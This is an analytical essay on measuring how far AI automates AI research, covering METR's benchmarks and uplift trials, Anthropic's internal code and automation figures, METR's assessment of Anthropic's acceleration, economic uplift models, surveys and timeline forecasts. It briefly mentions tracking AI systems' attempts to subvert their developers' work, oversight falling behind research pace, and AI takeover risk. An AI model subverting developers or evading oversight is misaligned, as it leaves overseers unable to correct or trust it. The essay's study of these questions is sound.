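*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare people and AI on AI research. It used seven research engineering tasks and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly won. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The result depended largely on the time limit because the agents started quickly but made poorer use of extra time.

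METR's newer tests include Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, one of five tasks METR (2026) used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong performance on it was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged that model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

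In both RE-Bench and the speedrun, the goal is exact and software can calculate the score. The AI may be free to choose its methods, but it doesn't have to decide what success means. METR (2026) found that this mattered when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

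The November update included two tests of this sort of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

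News reports differ somewhat on how close the models came. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, while Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These accounts may be compatible, since a design could meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use. Either way, the models have improved, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The scores also depend on the taste of one organisation's staff, who may be wrong about which evaluations will prove useful.

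GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, covers recursive self-improvement and alignment as well as fields such as chip design and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores 12 percent. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but a low score doesn't show that AI is worse than people, who might also score badly on tasks chosen to be hard for the best models.

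### Whether AI makes skilled people faster

Another kind of experiment measures how using AI changes the speed of people's work. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

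That result is for the AI of early 2025 and is little guide to current models. It still shows that even experts can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up, so surveys of programmers are weak evidence of a research speed-up.

METR then repeated the trial with newer models, and its *Progress Report* says that these do appear to speed programmers up materially. But the trial had become unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, rather than risk having to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the programmer withholds the first five, the trial will find no effect. For this reason, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

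Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time for a single task no longer measured their output. Someone who used to finish one task an hour might now take two hours over each but do three at the same time, finishing 50 percent more work.

METR has since tried a method that avoids both problems. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

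Everyone in this pilot used AI, so the figure measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. Such gains can't be multiplied to get the speed-up for AI research as a whole, because the job was a single well-specified task, and bottlenecks elsewhere in a project, like those that Jones and Demirer and colleagues describe, could offset much of the gain.

### Which parts of the definition AI now meets

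The proofs and physics calculations go well beyond the modest advantage that Newman's definition requires, but they are well-specified tasks, which his definition excludes. Freelance projects are closer to what he meant, and on those the best AI was approaching professional quality but had not reached it by November 2026. In AI research, models are strong at engineering with a clear target and weaker at deciding what to measure or which evidence matters. METR thinks Mythos 5.2 probably can't automate the whole job, which suggests that the intermediate stage has not begun for AI research as a whole.

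The case is less clear for individual parts of the research. A lab that needs a difficult calculation or a faster training program may already get better work from AI than from most of its staff. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected this uneven ability. It means that the AI Futures Project's first milestone, the automated coder, could arrive while AI's research judgement still lags. None of these tests removes the human coders from a real lab, so none can directly confirm that AI has reached that milestone.

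Longer benchmarks won't entirely fill that gap. It may take months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then the model that chose it will be out of date. Test designers also need tasks that finish on time and that someone can mark, so they tend to return to well-specified work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, or whether that automation speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work. They propose tracking what happens in real AI development, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than labour.

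## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so their records can show whether humans or AI do the work and how fast it goes, which benchmarks cannot. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures and let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they used to. It is much less certain how much of that speedup AI caused, partly because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful.

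### Code, surveys and judgement

Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

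Those figures were soon out of date. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure and the earlier eightfold one count code in the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. That is probably better evidence of how easy code has become to produce than of how much research got done. Anthropic called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

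Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

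The article also reports that on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. But a separate copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and it may share the blind spots of the model it was grading.

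Research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic tested it using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, such as following a bad lead while investigating a crash. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview, which is five months newer.

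The researcher had made a mistake at all 129 moments, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. Newer models do better on the same moments, so this kind of judgement seems to be improving, at least when the problem is already chosen and only the next step is undecided.

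Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. It also found that human review had become a bottleneck because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the codebase before it can be merged. In a retrospective check, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

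### How much of the research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure who was in charge of its research and development work, which lines of code don't show. It rated samples of the work on a scale of automation from AL0 to AL5, and Claude did most of the rating. By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

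The increase is large enough that moderate errors in the ratings would not erase it. The exact level is less reliable, because it depends on where the scale separates helping from leading and on how a Claude model classifies each piece of work. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how important that work is. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people still made the few decisions that matter most.

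Jones's model of research gives a rough idea of what 26 percent could mean for speed. Human tasks make up two thirds of the research budget in that model, so an infinitely good AI that took over 26 percent of them would free about 17 percent of the budget. If everything else stayed the same, then

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.17)² ≈ 1.5

The limit is about four times only if the machines that labs already use become infinitely good too. Work that Claude leads also takes up a supervisor's time, so the gain from this work alone should be less than 1.5 times.

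### From lines of code to research speed

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift, which he defines as how much faster people would have to do everything in their job to match what they now achieve with AI. Not all of his METR colleagues agreed with his assumptions or conclusion.

He starts with a standard economic formula, in which research output depends on the amount of code and the amount of everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results:

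output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, then

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. To test how much that matters, Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution σ, which here measures how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other research work. One would expect the answer to change a great deal, but it hardly does:

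| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly three whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they soon have enough of it and move on to other things, so an eightfold increase in code must mean that coding has become extremely fast. The time they save goes into the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller gain in speed produces eight times as much code.

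The answer's stability across values of σ is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that the answer is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the earlier figure of 8. At Anthropic's later figure of 45 times, his formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2. Research speed is therefore much harder to estimate from the newer data, even if every line of code is as useful as before.

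AI probably speeds up less valuable code more. Adjusting for this lowered Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is near the middle of that range, its real output rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.

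Kwa takes this problem seriously but thinks wordiness can't explain most of the rise in code per person after late 2025. AI already wrote most of the code then, and code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after that, though newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

A bigger worry is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and half of the output is nearly worthless after adjusting for that, then useful output has risen 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

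Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 for programmers on GitHub. If the same figure applied to Anthropic, Kwa's model would imply that AI makes coding about 270 times faster and that researchers spend 1.5 percent of their time on it. That is hard to believe, so either Anthropic's researchers can use extra code much more easily than ordinary programmers can, or they are producing a lot of code that adds little.

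Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He left out AI's help with other work. If AI made that work just 1.3 times faster, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

To turn researcher uplift into a research speed-up, Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research and development speed-up ≈ uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

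With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times faster, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, while its staff reported getting four times as much done.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined the pace of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried it out. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff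 numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

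| Version of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR said it would not be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

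The choice of analysis matters a great deal here, because an increase of 1.1 times would barely be worth reporting and one of 2.9 times would be dramatic. The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on some of the benchmarks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic "is developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but METR measured something narrower. A model could improve twice as fast at tasks with checkable answers without improving any faster at deciding what is worth researching.

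*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

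The difference between "just under two" and "about two" is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

### How METR decided that AI was responsible

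METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Only part of its reasoning is public. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the extra progress probably came from better algorithms, data and training methods. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first burst of acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI caused most of the acceleration since then. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

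The 80 percent figure can be turned into a research speed-up. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra progress, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and

research speed-up = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

That is close to the 1.8 Kwa derived from code output four months earlier. The methods use different data, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures could easily be wrong by half.

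METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. A large acceleration of research therefore seems possible well before AI can do all of the research itself.

METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This bears directly on the debate over whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered the right ones.

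### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

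Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR acknowledges that outsiders have to rely on its judgement of this evidence more than would be ideal.

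That judgement deserves some weight because the people who reached it changed their minds after seeing confidential data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

However, METR depends on companies for access and says it could lose some of that access if it criticises redactions. One member of its team discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and received an offer, but turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

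### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic trained bigger models. Mythos Preview appears to have been larger than the Opus models before it, and a one-off increase in size could produce a jump in scores that looks like faster progress. If so, later models would go back to improving at the old rate.

METR's data on training compute count against this, and so do the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old trend, but that the internal models cannot. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

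The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models on several measures.

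According to nostalgebraist, that earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and perhaps for the same reason. Anthropic may just have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

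Industry-wide figures can accelerate even when no single company does, which is another reason to measure each company separately. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold, even if neither company was growing faster than before. In the same way, the best score in the industry can start rising faster just because a different company has taken the lead.

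METR agrees with nostalgebraist that other factors helped start the acceleration, but they disagree about what has kept it going. OpenAI's experience shows that a new training method can sustain a faster pace for more than a year without much help from AI, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic is weak evidence by itself that AI is sustaining it.

The explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic only adopted a better training method, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, or slow as the method's benefits run out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, they should rise even faster. About a year of scores is too little to tell these apart, particularly when the benchmarks are nearly saturated. For now, METR's attribution to AI is plausible but not established, and it depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

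### What doubled progress implies about researchers

Cotra infers from the overall pace that, if AI did cause the doubling, it must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute as well as from better algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, then algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total:

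0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If algorithms provided two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for the possibility that AI caused only part of the doubling.

Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has stayed on its earlier trend, making algorithms improve two to three times faster requires speeding up researchers' labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to compensate, so AI has to provide more help each month to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the required speedup in labour is now about tenfold.

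This would be like every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is a larger gain than Anthropic could have achieved by hiring. Cotra notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own uplift at about 12 times. Those reports are weak evidence, because people have judged such gains badly before.

Cotra's estimate is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa counted only the gains from coding agents in the spring, while Cotra included all the help researchers were getting by the autumn. She also considers what it takes to double overall progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs, whereas Kwa's rule covers only research and development. Both assume that labour and experiments can partly replace each other. The larger weakness in Cotra's argument is that she assumes what caused the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that a training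 method caused most of it, researchers may be far less than ten times as productive.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has described its progress in terms of the human jobs its AI could do. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI made its announcement about the intern in September 2026.

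A job title like "intern" is easy to understand, but it is hard to check whether an AI system fits it. An intern usually carries out work that somebody else has chosen, and Anthropic already reported in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. An automated intern that only did such work would fall well short of the superhuman AI researcher that marks the start of the intermediate stage for AI research. It could still change the pace of research considerably, since a company can run as many interns as its chips allow.

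### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes measurements that would make these claims easier to compare. One is capital's share of research spending, which should rise if AI is replacing researchers. That share could also rise because chips became more expensive or experiments grew larger, so a rise alone would not show that AI is replacing researchers.

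Another useful measure, especially for Kwa's calculation, is how researchers spend their time. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, σ is close to 1, whereas a much lower share would mean that code is a poor substitute for the rest of their work. Anthropic could measure this with a simple time study and publish the result without revealing anything about its algorithms.

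Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to track attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers' work, and whether people's ability to oversee research keeps up with its pace. Companies cannot learn this from output figures. A lab that merges eight times as much code with the same number of human reviewers may be moving faster partly because it is checking less.

In September, Anthropic reported that roughly 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. This figure doesn't show how much safety research the company does, since some of that work needs little compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

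## Past cases, surveys and forecasts

The best measurements from inside AI companies cover about a year at one company. Longer records of tasks at which machines overtook people long ago give some idea of how long AI tends to stay near human level. Surveys and dated forecasts extend further into the future, and enough of their predicted dates have passed to check their accuracy.

### How long machines took to pass people

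AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long computers took to cross the range of human ability at several tasks. In chess, they took around 50 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. In Go, they took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In draughts, they took about 38 years, ending in 1994 (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020).

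In the ImageNet test of image recognition, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

In the board games, most of those years went on getting from beginner to expert. The intermediate stage concerns what comes next, the stretch from expert level to well beyond it. The dates of famous matches give a rough measure of that:

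| Game | Beginner to superhuman | Expert to clearly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 38 years | about 4 years (1990–1994) |
| Chess | about 50 years | 9 to 18 years (1988 to 1997 or 2006) |
| Go | over 30 years | under 2 years (2015–2017) |

A computer first beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match against a leading program in 2002 and did not lose one until 2006, so either 1997 or 2006 can be taken as the year computers overtook the best human players. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo went from its first win over a professional to beating the world's top player in 19 months.

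These cases are a loose guide to AI research. They all have clear scores, which made it possible to time them. The number of years also depends on how much effort people put in. For decades, small teams wrote chess programs for slow machines, whereas AI research now attracts enormous amounts of money and talent. If AI speeds up its own development, the crossing also gets shorter, since three years of progress at the normal pace takes a year and a half at double the pace.

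*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the stronger claim that almost as soon as AI can do something at all, it far outstrips every human at it. If so, the intermediate stage would be very short. A critic replied online that this was false for chess, essay writing and programming, and true for Go only if "doing it at all" means beating a top professional. A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was hyperbolic and proposed instead that once AI can compete with professionals, it usually surpasses them within a handful of years. This weaker claim fits draughts and Go, but not chess.

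The critic thought the weaker version changed the argument a great deal, because several years of roughly human-level AI would leave the world much better prepared. The critic estimated that three such years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about two-thirds.

In Second Thoughts, Newman had already argued nearly the opposite of MIRI's original claim. He thought that machines overtake people later at more open-ended tasks, and by a smaller margin. He noted that even in chess, the best computer could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen. He therefore expected the intermediate stage to last years, if not decades, and thought it might not end in an intelligence explosion.

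### Mathematics and programming since 2023

Progress in mathematics has been closer to what MIRI would expect. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about as well on a set of FrontierMath questions as an average team of strong students and specialists. The best score on the benchmark rose from 40 percent at the end of that year to 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That same month, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem on Chandra and colleagues' list. In under two years, AI went from matching a good team to solving problems that no specialist had been able to solve, which is about as fast as it progressed in Go.

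When Newman wrote his essay, AI could not handle any large piece of software. By 2026 it could complete some very large software tasks, but only if the result was easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon on such tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's test set. He had expected it to be only about four times as long. At 20 times, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about six working weeks.

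Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may have been smaller in work that is harder to check.

So Newman seems to have been right that AI would surpass humans later at open-ended work, but the delay may be short. AI's score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41 percent in 13 months. It is still unknown whether AI's lead will also be smaller at such work, because AI does not yet lead there.

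### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

Seventeen of them described a similar path. At first AI makes researchers faster, but people still have to check everything. Then it handles parts of a project by itself while people choose the direction. Finally it runs whole research cycles, and, as one professor put it, "the human will become the bottleneck". The intermediate stage would begin around this last step.

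The interviewees disagreed about how hard the last step is. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen people distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having ideas would be harder for AI. Two interviewees thought ideas were easy to come up with but hard to judge. A PhD student said this judgment might be hard to learn because models tend to learn what is typical, and most research ideas are mediocre while a few are extremely valuable.

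Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Sixteen expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers have seen unreleased models, and one recalled that many earlier arguments that progress would stall had "just turned out to be false". But companies have investors to impress, and people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join them. Academics face the opposite pressure. One said that a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

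The interviews are much more useful for the reasons people gave than for the numbers, which deserve little weight. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. One researcher devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted some of the responses into them.

One interviewee, a company researcher, thought that AI might need another five doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon, which would have taken about three years at the seven-month doubling time METR had measured up to then. But according to news reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finishing week-long tasks by November 2026, about 15 months after the interviews began.

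Such progress may become harder for outsiders to follow. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

### A forecasting panel's 2050

A much larger survey from April and May 2026 gives far later dates, though for a different milestone. The survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

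The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

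The condition makes 2050 sound earlier than it is. If there is a 20 percent chance that the milestone never arrives this century, the overall chance reaches one half only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent:

0.8 × 62.5% = 50%

That is halfway between 50 and 75 percent, so a straight line between the experts' dates gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

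Even if that late date is right, the intermediate stage could still start early in AI research. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still not meet the institute's milestone because it was worse than good professionals in one occupation or cost too much. The forecast is more relevant to Newman's broad definition, which covers almost all economically meaningful tasks.

Panels like this combine many views and record forecasts that people can later score for accuracy. But a median can hide deep disagreement, and this panel's short-term forecasts quickly went out of date. Experts expected AI's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

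### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in detail instead of giving a range of dates. In its scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, so the intermediate stage would last well under a year.

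The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. This can happen when the later possibilities are spread over many years. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2030.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the 21 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the start of the explosion to late 2027. The scenario's one-year run from automated coding to superintelligence would then take about a year and a half and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated that the run would last from mid-2028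 to mid-2030.

Their own forecasts at the time were later still. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. So they think it quite possible that AI will go from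 surpassing researchers to surpassing nearly everyone within the same year.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
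| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those data. If that interpretation is wrong, several of the dates would shift together.

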